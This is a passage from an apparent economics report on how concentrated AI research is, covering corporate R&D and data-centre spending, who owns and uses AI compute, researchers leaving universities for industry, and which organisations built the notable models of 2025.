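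Whether a few companies dominate is a separate question, and the best source on it is the European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard*. It covers the 2,000 companies that invest most in R&D, which together account for over 90% of the world's business-funded R&D. They invested €1,446 billion in the 2024 financial year. The top five were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, puts their combined share at around 15%, double their share a decade earlier:

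0.15 × €1,446 billion ≈ €217 billion

Amazon came first with €65.3 billion, according to İKV, a Turkish foundation that follows EU policy. The other four therefore averaged about €38 billion each.

Despite these enormous budgets, corporate R&D as a whole is not concentrated. Amazon's share is about 4.5%, and no company outside the top five can have more than about 2.6%. Even if spending were split as unevenly as these figures allow, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the 2,000 companies would be below 300, and moderate concentration starts at 1,000. More than half of the R&D comes from outside the digital industries, with health companies accounting for 19.9% of the total and carmakers for 13.6%.

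The doubling may also overstate the trend, because it follows today's five leaders back in time, and companies that lead now are likely to have grown quickly. The top five of a decade ago must have had at least as large a share as today's five had then, so the share of the top five has at most doubled.

The Scoreboard's coverage changed over the same period, but this probably matters less. According to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, 2,500 companies accounted for 90% of the world's private R&D in 2014, and 2,000 did in 2024. Because both lists cover about the same proportion of the total, shares calculated from them are roughly comparable. The drop in the number of companies that make up 90% is also a sign of rising concentration.

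The €217 billion includes some spending that isn't research, because the Scoreboard relies on company accounts. Amazon is the hardest case because its annual report has no separate line for R&D, only "technology and infrastructure" costs, which combine the pay of people developing new products with the cost of maintaining its online shops and running computer systems. Any R&D figure for Amazon is therefore either an estimate or includes a good deal of other work. If the five companies divided their spending as American organisations do on average, about a third of the total, or €72 billion, would be basic or applied research, but their real proportion could be quite different.

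A company's R&D figure can also leave out research that the company finances. The OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026) explains that large companies' R&D figures did not include the first wave of spending on AI research because their partner start-ups did most of the research. The large companies did not necessarily disclose their investments in these start-ups as R&D.

Gibson reports that R&D spending by an OECD panel of 60 of the largest corporate investors grew by 5.6% in real terms in 2025 and was 13.9% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Software and computer-services companies raised their spending by 23% and hardware companies by 20%, compared with 2% in the life sciences. Carmakers and aerospace companies spent less. The five companies' share has probably risen since 2024, though the three companies with the fastest growth included Nvidia and Samsung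 as well as Meta.

### Capital spending on data centres

The much larger sums in news reports about AI are usually capital spending, which pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The table gives companies' forecasts of their capital spending for 2026. The forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's running tally, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which adds SpaceX.

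| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| SpaceX | not listed | up to $88 billion |

The first four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). With SpaceX the total could reach $828 billion, and Oracle's data centres would add more. That is close to what the United States spent on R&D in 2023, but most of it isn't research. The same chips can train an experimental model, answer customers' questions or choose which advertisements to show.

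Adding capital spending to R&D would also count some costs twice. A company records the full price of a server as capital spending when it buys it, then spreads the cost over the years of use. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly for computing infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money, or roughly $33 billion, went to servers and networking equipment that lasts about six years, which adds about $5.6 billion a year to Alphabet's costs. Any part of this yearly cost that comes from research use can appear again in the R&D figure.

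Capital spending has grown faster than research spending at the companies building data centres. EconoTimes' *US tech firms lift investment to 22% of assets* (2026), citing another St. Louis Fed study, reports that ten large American technology companies raised their combined spending on capital and research from 12.5% of their assets in early 2018 to 22% in early 2026. Capital spending drove the latest increase, while research spending fell from its 2023 peak as a share of assets. Research budgets may still have grown in dollars, because the new data centres also increase the companies' assets.

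The construction is using up the spare cash that has often paid for long-horizon projects. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (the cash left from their operations after capital spending) fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. In the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. If investors lose patience, the companies will probably find it easier to cut research projects that have no product than data centres that already have tenants.

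### Who owns AI computing power

Companies have overtaken governments and universities as owners of AI computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In 2019, the leading clusters included government and academic machines such as Summit, a US government supercomputer.

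Public computing capacity grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. Six years at the public rate is a 34-fold increase, so a university researcher today may well have access to far more computing power than in 2019 and still be further behind the leading companies.

Epoch AI calculates these shares from a list of individual clusters with their owners, chips and opening dates. Where the number of chips is unknown, it often infers the number from the reported power supply, and it marks some entries as rough estimates. The list relies heavily on press reports and company announcements, so it can miss secret company or government clusters. The private share doubled, so a fair amount of error would not change the conclusion that it rose, but the 80% is approximate.

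A second dataset, from Epoch AI, shows that the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses company earnings, analysts' figures and news reports to estimate how many AI chips each manufacturer sold, then converts those numbers into H100 equivalents. One of Google's newest chips can perform about 2.3 times as many basic operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers and repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values to get a range.

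The result measures control rather than legal ownership. Epoch AI attributes some data centres to a technology company even though outside investors own part of them, and it attributes rented chips to the company that rents them out. Manufacturers may also record a sale weeks or months before the chips are running.

Google alone holds about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. If the other three hyperscalers split the rest of the 71% equally, the five would contribute about 1,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and an unequal split would contribute more. AI compute is therefore at least moderately concentrated by the American merger thresholds, and several times as concentrated as corporate R&D. Four of the five owners, all but Oracle, count as large technology firms here. Apple also counts as one but isn't among the five.

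Government sponsorship does little to change this. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to projects that governments outside the United States support to build national AI capacity, but companies seem to own most of those projects.

### Who uses it

Ownership figures are a poor guide to how much compute goes into building frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI division of SpaceX. The final column compares each estimate with a world total of 16 million H100 equivalents in operation.

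| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The best estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, or 38% of the total running. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also put their combined share at probably under half. The share depends on how quickly data centres install new chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running. If it takes six months,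 only about 12 million were, and the five developers' share would be 51%.

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts power into chips using the manufacturers' specifications and checks the result against reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI had about 390,000 H100 equivalents at the start of that year and 1.74 million at the end. The average of the two would provide about 9.3 billion chip-hours in a year, so $16 billion implies a price of about $1.70 per chip-hour, which is plausible for a very large customer.

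The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, over 70% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud computing bill for 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's, though rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference. For Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the main uncertainty is how their parent companies divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes some use of Gemini models by business customers.

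Much of the remaining compute probably runs less advanced language models, freely downloadable ones, and systems that recommend videos or advertisements. Frontier developers don't use all of their compute for research either. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between R&D, including training, and serving users. If the other four leading developers did the same, R&D at all five used about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Rapid data centre construction is therefore weak evidence that research is growing as quickly.

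The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute may grow quickly. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since chipmakers and investors may not be able to keep up. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

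### Renting from competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, none of which a large technology firm controls, account for 58% of the compute that the five developers use. Large technology firms therefore don't lead the frontier in compute use. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Their research depends on companies that also develop AI models.

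A company that rents out computing power can affect a customer's research without owning it. It can raise prices, give its own laboratory the first of the new chips, or decline to renew a contract. Google has to divide its chips between DeepMind and cloud customers such as Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so developers without their own hardware had to pay more to run the same experiments. Switching providers also takes time, because software written for Amazon's or Google's chips needs changes before it runs well on Nvidia's.

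Both companies have reduced the risk by adding suppliers. OpenAI signed contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave, then rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A year's rent to SpaceX can exceed what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Having several suppliers makes each company less dependent on any one of them, but SpaceX is another competitor, and few companies can supply so many chips at once. Anthropic also planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026, which would protect it from rising rents, but it would still depend on Google as a manufacturer.

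Cloud companies and their largest customers depend on each other. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and cloud companies that build on this scale need large customers to pay for it. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic leverage in negotiations. Large technology firms also rent computing capacity. Meta has contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, Microsoft rents from smaller cloud companies, and Google rents from SpaceX. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

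Because researchers can rent computing power, the large technology firms that supply it do not always control the research done with it. Amazon and Microsoft are strong suppliers of computing power, but their own laboratories appear to be well behind those of Google and Meta. They can profit from frontier research, and perhaps limit it, without choosing what the researchers study.

### What universities can and can't afford

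Universities can rent chips for a few weeks instead of building a data centre, which is enough for many experiments. For others, the obstacle is fixed cost, the money researchers have to spend before they get any result and can't reduce by asking a smaller question. They can test an idea on a tenth of the data or chips, but that produces a smaller model, which may not behave like a large one.

The table shows the difference for three hypothetical experiments at $2 an hour per H100, which is close to what OpenAI seems to have paid plus the 2026 increase. The final column compares each cost with the $4.0 billion that all American universities together spent on computer and information science in fiscal 2024.

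| Invented experiment | Chips and time | Rental cost | Share of university spending on computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study or adapt a small existing model | 8 chips for a month | $12,000 | 0.0003% |
| Train a medium-sized model from scratch | 1,000 chips for three months | $4.4 million | 0.1% |
| Train a very large model from scratch | 100,000 chips for three months | $438 million | 11% |

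An ordinary research grant could cover the first experiment. The second would need a large grant or a share of a public supercomputer. Even without staff costs, the third would take a ninth of the national budget for the subject, which hundreds of universities share.

Researchers also need more than one training run. To find out whether a change in training makes a large model more reliable, they have to train the model with and without the change, which doubles the cost. They also need many smaller trials to choose which change to test. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Even a university that raised the money to train one large model would still lack most of what a company spends to learn how to build it.

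Plenty of valuable work avoids these costs. Mathematical theory needs few or no chips. Researchers can first try new training methods on small models, as long as someone later checks that the methods work on large ones. They can also download models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and then test how these models behave or examine how they work inside. Some of these models are not far behind the best, so this research can stay fairly close to the frontier.

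However, published weights don't let a university repeat the training. Researchers can study the inner workings of a finished model, but to learn how different data or a different training method would have changed it, they need a new training run. Only a few companies can pay for one at the largest scale.

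## Where researchers work and what happens when they move

About two thirds of American AI researchers now work outside universities, up from just under half in 2001. Companies recruit many of them early in their careers, pay the best of them several times what a university would, and publish far less of their work. Universities still have more AI researchers than they did in 2001, because the whole field has grown.

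### The shift out of universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings to track researchers who stop publishing after joining a company. It follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. It counts someone as an AI researcher if they have published more papers in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision, than in any other subject.

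Industry's share of these researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" covers every employer except universities, colleges and some training schools, so it includes hospitals as well as technology companies. People also count as researchers once they have published a paper, even if they now manage a product. This may be why industry's share of AI papers grew much less, from 27% to 32%. The 68% figure is good evidence that people trained in AI research mostly work outside universities, but it doesn't measure how many still do research or whether they are concentrated in a few companies.

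The table compares the two groups. The pay figures are for 2001 and 2021, in 2015 dollars, and each is the threshold for the top 10% or 1% of earners.

| | Universities, early 2000s | Universities, about 2020 | Industry, early 2000s | Industry, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the data | 3,800 | 12,000 | 3,500 | 22,500 |
| Median age | 42 | 42 | 39 | 37 |
| Share who are women | 16% | 29% | 19% | 23% |
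| Pay threshold, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Pay threshold, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 | $595,000 | $1.94 million |

Universities had about three times as many AI researchers by 2020, while industry had more than six times as many.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used online professional profiles to trace the job histories of about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. Among those with PhDs, the share working in industry three years after graduation rose from 39% for the class of 2005 to 53% for the class of 2020. The share at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft rose from about 5% to 11%, while the share in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%.

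The five large technology firms and IBM together hired about a fifth of the 2020 PhDs who went into industry. That is a large share for six companies, but other employers hired most of these graduates.

More recently, new AI PhDs have shifted towards academia. Stanford HAI found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia. Industry's share must therefore have fallen, although Stanford HAI's summary describes it as flat. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a commentary on the report, gives industry's share as 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024. Given the 22% growth in new PhDs, those shares mean that industry hired about the same number in both years.

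Industry still hired twice as many of the 2024 graduates as academia did. In 2011, each hired about 41% of graduates, according to an earlier edition of the index cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The recent change may also be temporary, because a first academic job is often a postdoc, a research post lasting a few years, and postdocs are among the people companies recruit most successfully.

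### Who leaves

AI researchers under 40 are about six times as likely as their older colleagues to leave a university for industry. In 2021, 6.6% of the younger group left, compared with 1.1% of the older group. The rate for all ages rose from 2.2% to 3.4% a year over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later.

Among younger researchers, the recent increase came from moves to companies more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The share moving to these companies each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the share moving to younger or smaller companies stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, which large companies already had.

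The definition of an established company may account for part of the increase. Google was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in 2018, so moves to Google may have switched category around then. Meta and OpenAI were too young to count as established companies in 2021, but an old bank or carmaker would have counted. The figures show that large employers attracted more young researchers, but they are a poor measure of hiring by large technology firms.

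Companies also recruit internationally. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, the share of industry's AI researchers born in the United States fell from 51% to 45%, while the share born in China rose from 15% to 19% and the share born in India from 8% to 10%. The number of American-born researchers in industry still grew by about 4,300.

### Pay

Among AI researchers, the gap between industry and university pay at the top 1% threshold grew by about 400%, from $294,000 in 2001 to about $1.5 million in 2021. The equivalent gap for scientists in all fields grew by 75%. Average pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22% after inflation, probably because the data came to include more PhD students and part-time teachers, who earn less than professors.

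The industry figures are probably too low, since they exclude unexercised share options and any later rise in share value. They also end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher who had co-founded a start-up. That is over $60 million a year, more than twenty times the 2021 threshold for the top 1% even after adjusting for inflation. One extreme offer doesn't show what most researchers earn, but universities can't match even the 2021 figures for more than a few people. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* recommends that universities support researchers at every level instead of trying to match industry pay.

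Comparing people who changed jobs gives a better idea of what an ordinary researcher gains. Three years after leaving a university for industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than similar researchers who had moved between universities. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%.

The 63% premium for AI researchers is well above the 20 to 30% for biologists that Aghion and colleagues cite in support of their model. To recover the extra wages, a company would have to raise the chance of success by 63% by directing its scientists' work. If only wages mattered, universities should therefore keep a larger share of AI research than of biology. But the cost of computing power favors companies, and academics also leave universities to get access to it.

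### How companies find researchers

Companies look for published papers when hiring, much as universities do. In the data of Miserocchi and colleagues, each AI paper that a student published before finishing a PhD was associated with an increase of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of a first job at one of the six firms, or about 9% of the average chance. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs instead. This could simply be because students who already want to work at Google choose to study AI.

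The economists used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, to test whether a paper itself changes a researcher's career. ICLR publishes both accepted and rejected papers, along with the reviewers' ratings. Luck plays a large part in which borderline papers are accepted. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, about 60% of accepted papers were rejected when a different editor handled them.

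Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They left out those already employed by one of the six firms and compared how the others' careers changed:

effect of acceptance = change for accepted authors − change for similar rejected authors

The "change" is the change in the share working for one of the six firms. To make the rejected authors similar to the accepted ones, the economists estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the paper's ratings and the author's age, education, earlier papers and previous jobs. Each rejected author then received a weight of:

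p / (1 − p)

A rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance counts as four people, while one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person, so the comparison relies mainly on rejected authors who could easily have been accepted. In the preferred version, the economists chose the estimated chances of acceptance so that the two groups had the same averages on all these characteristics.

Acceptance raised the chance of working for one of the six firms by 2.9 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. It was about 2 points for academics in more established jobs, so competition for AI researchers starts well before they become professors.

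The method assumes that the two groups' careers would otherwise have developed the same way. That may not be quite true, because accepted papers' average rating was still 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale after the weighting. Editors may also have noticed strengths that the ratings missed. Successful authors may also update their online profiles more often, which would make them appear to get more jobs. The economists checked this and found that accepted authors were no more likely to report having a full-time job.

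The effect also differed between men and women. Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised men's chances of joining one of the six firms but not of getting a tenure-track job. For women, it raised the chance of having a tenure-track job one to two years later by about 7 percentage points but had no lasting effect on joining the firms. The groups were fairly small (2,354 men and 728 women), but the pattern fits the faster growth in women's share of university researchers.

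### Papers and patents after a move

Researchers publish much less once they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Both groups chose to change jobs, so the comparison partly accounts for the disruption that any move causes. After three years, those who joined industry published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents than those who moved to another university.

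The increase in patents starts from a very small base. Before moving, these researchers averaged 0.06 patents a year each, or one every 17 years. A 530% increase brings that to about 0.38 a year, or one every two to three years. Their papers fell by about 1.4 a year, from 2.09 to about 0.7.

The patent estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about twice as many patents to about eighteen times as many, while the interval for papers runs from 57% to 71% fewer. More patents may not mean more inventions, since a company may patent something that a university researcher would only have published. The study includes only people who stayed outside universities for several years, so it excludes academics who returned after a year at a company.

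Miserocchi and colleagues compared people whose first move was to one of the six firms with people whose first move was to a tenure-track job. Five years later, those at the firms published 57% fewer papers overall, with 46% fewer in AI and 65% fewer in other areas of computer science. Multiplying these differences by the number of people who joined the firms gives a loss of about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas each year.

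The economists treat these totals with caution because future recruits published more and more in the years before they moved, especially in AI. If they did so to attract a job offer, their output would have dropped anyway and the estimate is too high. If they were improving as researchers, they would have published even more had they stayed at a university, and the estimate is too low.

The totals also depend on whether someone else fills the university jobs that recruits would have taken. Tenure-track posts are limited, and another researcher often fills the one that a recruit to Google might have held. The public then loses only the difference between the two researchers' papers, so 1,050 is probably better read as the output the recruits themselves would have added than as a shortfall across the field.

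The six firms also seem to hire more productive researchers than other companies do. Before moving, their recruits had published more than future tenure-track academics had. In the census data, which cover all of industry, people who left for industry had instead published less than those who changed university, at 2.09 papers a year compared with 3.39. Large technology firms may therefore account for more of the loss of leading researchers than their share of hiring suggests.

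After joining one of the six firms, researchers published fewer papers, so the public sees less of their work. They became more likely to produce AI papers in the top tenth by citations, but less likely to produce such highly cited papers in other areas of computer science. They were also about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that other researchers cited.

### The departures of 2026

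Professors' departures seem to have accelerated in 2026. The Information named several who had joined AI companies by July, 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical. OpenAI has recruited people who study black holes, string theory and pure mathematics, according to 爱范儿, which also cites The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

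Eighty professors are a small share of the researchers who move. In 2021, 3.4% of AI researchers in American universities left. At that rate, about 400 of the roughly 12,000 would leave each year, most of them young. But professors train students and lead research groups, so a professor's departure affects more people.

The companies now recruit well beyond computer science. Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia after May, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Chad Jones, a Stanford economist, joined Anthropic while on leave. Jones and Andrew Hall are both away from Stanford's business school this year. Its dean, Sarah Soule, has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*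 (2026).

*Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly growing demand for professors who specialise in the philosophy of AI, in an otherwise bleak job market for the humanities. Very few academics have this specialism, so hiring them does little to offset the movement of computer scientists into industry.

Academics on leave can still return, so it is too early to count all of them as losses. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Information that most colleagues who had used a leave of absence to join AI companies would probably stay there. He thought it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment. The earlier finding that about 70% of leavers were still in industry after five years makes his prediction plausible, although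 that figure covers researchers of all ranks, not only those on leave.

Some academics have turned down jobs at AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) say that friends and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas have left for these companies. They point out that the companies' staff can use models months before the public. If most experts on AI's effects work inside the companies, fewer people outside will know enough to help govern what the companies build.

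### Effects on students

When professors leave, it can also affect whether students start companies. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left American universities and found that fewer students from those universities founded AI start-ups in the following years. Carnegie Mellon University lost 16 AI professors between 2004 and 2019, and the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Washington lost about a dozen each, according to *There's an AI brain drain in academia*, a summary of the study.

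The effect was larger when the replacements came from lower-ranked universities or did not have tenure. This suggests that students lost knowledge the departing professors would have passed on. If students had only become less interested in founding companies, the quality of the replacements should have mattered less. However, the number of start-ups is a narrow measure of teaching, because a student who takes a well-paid job instead of starting a company has not necessarily learned less.

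Research training is also at risk. Before Koyejo joined Meta, a PhD student Koyejo supervised at Stanford developed Marin 32B, an openly available language model. It was unclear in July whether Koyejo would continue to teach. Gonzalez describes a healthier arrangement in which academics spend time in industry, learn what works there and bring it back to their students, but this requires them to return.

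### Joint appointments

An academic can also work for a company without leaving the university. Before ChatGPT, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let established professors keep part-time university posts, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Fortune interviewed professors who disagreed about whether such arrangements had become rarer. In the census data, the share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true figures are probably higher, because the data omit most consulting income. The data end in 2021, so they don't show whether such arrangements have become rarer since then.

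Joint appointments appear to improve research by at least one measure, citations. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) studied 77,847 papers by 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time. At leading AI conferences, the average paper with corporate involvement received 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of that difference arose because companies recruited stronger researchers. But when Yue compared papers by the same person, those written with a company team still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method.

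The benefit was larger at companies that published more AI research, which suggests that their data, engineers and computers helped. But companies can also choose which results to publish, and other researchers may be more likely to notice a paper from Google. Either could raise citations without making the research better. Yue's results concern the influence of each paper rather than the number of papers, so they are compatible with the fall in publishing among people who leave universities altogether.

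### Leaving large technology firms

Large technology firms both recruit and lose researchers. Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist of Google and DeepMind, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, whose aims include better medicines, according to Pearlman's *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (2026). Other researchers have gone to frontier AI companies. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel left it for Anthropic, according to Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, a tally based on public records. A year earlier, Meta had gained researchers from OpenAI, at least twelve of whom moved there.

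These departures suggest that the five large technology firms cannot simply accumulate the best researchers. They are weaker evidence against the concentration of researchers in a small number of companies, because many who leave join one of a few other companies that build frontier models.

Researchers who leave that group to found a company sometimes return soon. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to 新智元. One of them, Lilian Weng, announced a departure on 27 July 2026 and was reported two days later to have joined OpenAI. Large companies also hire the leading staff of start-ups without buying the start-ups, and Sanders and Schneier put these companies' spending on such deals in the billions of dollars.

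## Who produces the leading AI systems, papers and patents

Companies built nearly all notable AI models of 2025, but the five large technology firms made only about a sixth of the models. Universities write most AI papers, and China accounts for about three quarters of AI patents.

### Who built the notable models of 2025

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and 5 with universities. Universities built 1 alone, and the other 2 came from elsewhere.

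Companies already dominated AI before ChatGPT. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in the journal *Science* that industry had taken the lead in AI research. Eastwood's *Study*, a summary of their work from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that companies built 96% of the largest models and held the top score on leading tests 91% of the time. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. The finding about models still holds, but companies' share of conference papers has since fallen.

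### How Epoch AI chooses the models

Stanford HAI's count comes from Epoch AI's database, which includes only models that somebody has actually trained. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any of these conditions:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
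- It was the best model of its time at a task of real interest, usually according to a recognised test.
- It has comparable historical importance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it to be as notable as the others.

About 30% of the models in the database qualify, or 1,128 of 3,731 in Epoch AI's documentation.

The conditions on cost and users favour companies, which have larger budgets and products to put their models in. If the most expensive model so far had cost $438 million, like the largest training run in the earlier rental-price example, a model would need to cost about $4.4 million to qualify on cost, which few university groups could afford.

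Any advantage that universities gain from citations is delayed, because citations take time to build up. Stanford HAI took its data in February 2026, when few models from 2025 could have had 5,000 citations, so some university models may join the list later. Epoch AI also follows news coverage and the releases of leading laboratories, so it usually adds prominent models within days but can take months to add others.

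Stanford HAI's full chapter lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while its web summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 and 35. The two versions may use data from different dates.

A university can get onto the list with a cheap model that does best on a specialised test, because a test can count as recognised with as few as ten entries from three research groups. The selection probably exaggerates the ratio of 87 to 1, but the result would hold unless Epoch AI had missed dozens of university models.

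### How concentrated model-building is

OpenAI, Google and the Chinese online retail and cloud company Alibaba together made 42 of the 95 models, or about 44%. Stanford HAI's chart gives model counts for 20 organisations, totalling 90. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) in the table is based on these counts.

| Organisation | Notable models in 2025 | Share of 90 | Points added to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
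| OpenAI | 19 | 21.1% | 446 |
| Google | 12 | 13.3% | 178 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 12.2% | 149 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7.8% | 60 |
| xAI | 5 | 5.6% | 31 |
| DeepSeek, LG, Tsinghua University | 4 each | 4.4% each | 59 in total |
| ByteDance, Meta, Moonshot, University of Illinois, Z.ai | 3 each | 3.3% each | 56 in total |
| MiniMax, Nvidia | 2 each | 2.2% each | 10 in total |
| Five others | 1 each | 1.1% each | 6 in total |
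| **Total** | **90** | **100%** | **995** |

An index of 995 is just below the threshold for moderate concentration and about the same as it would be for ten developers of equal size. If the denominator is all 95 models, the 20 organisations contribute 893 points, and developers missing from the chart would add only a few more. Both figures are approximate because the chart counts a joint model once for each organisation that worked on it.

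Google and Meta are the only large technology firms in the chart, and together they produced 15 of the 95 models (16%). If the chart shows the 20 most productive organisations, as it appears to, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each produced at most one. In that case, grouping OpenAI with Microsoft would barely change the index.

Large technology firms used to produce a bigger share of notable models. Google, Meta and Microsoft together produced 319 of the roughly 800 notable models from 2014 to 2025, or about 40%, though this also counts some joint models more than once. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared companies on several measures of research and found Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead. In 2025, Alibaba produced nearly four times as many notable models as Meta.

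The index is much higher when calculated for each country separately, at about 2,570 for the six American companies in the chart and about 2,170 for the eight Chinese ones. Both figures are above the threshold for high concentration, though including smaller companies would lower them somewhat. The national figures matter to anyone who can't use foreign models, for example because of security rules. For everyone else, companies in the other country provide much of the competition.

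### Ranking the models instead of counting them

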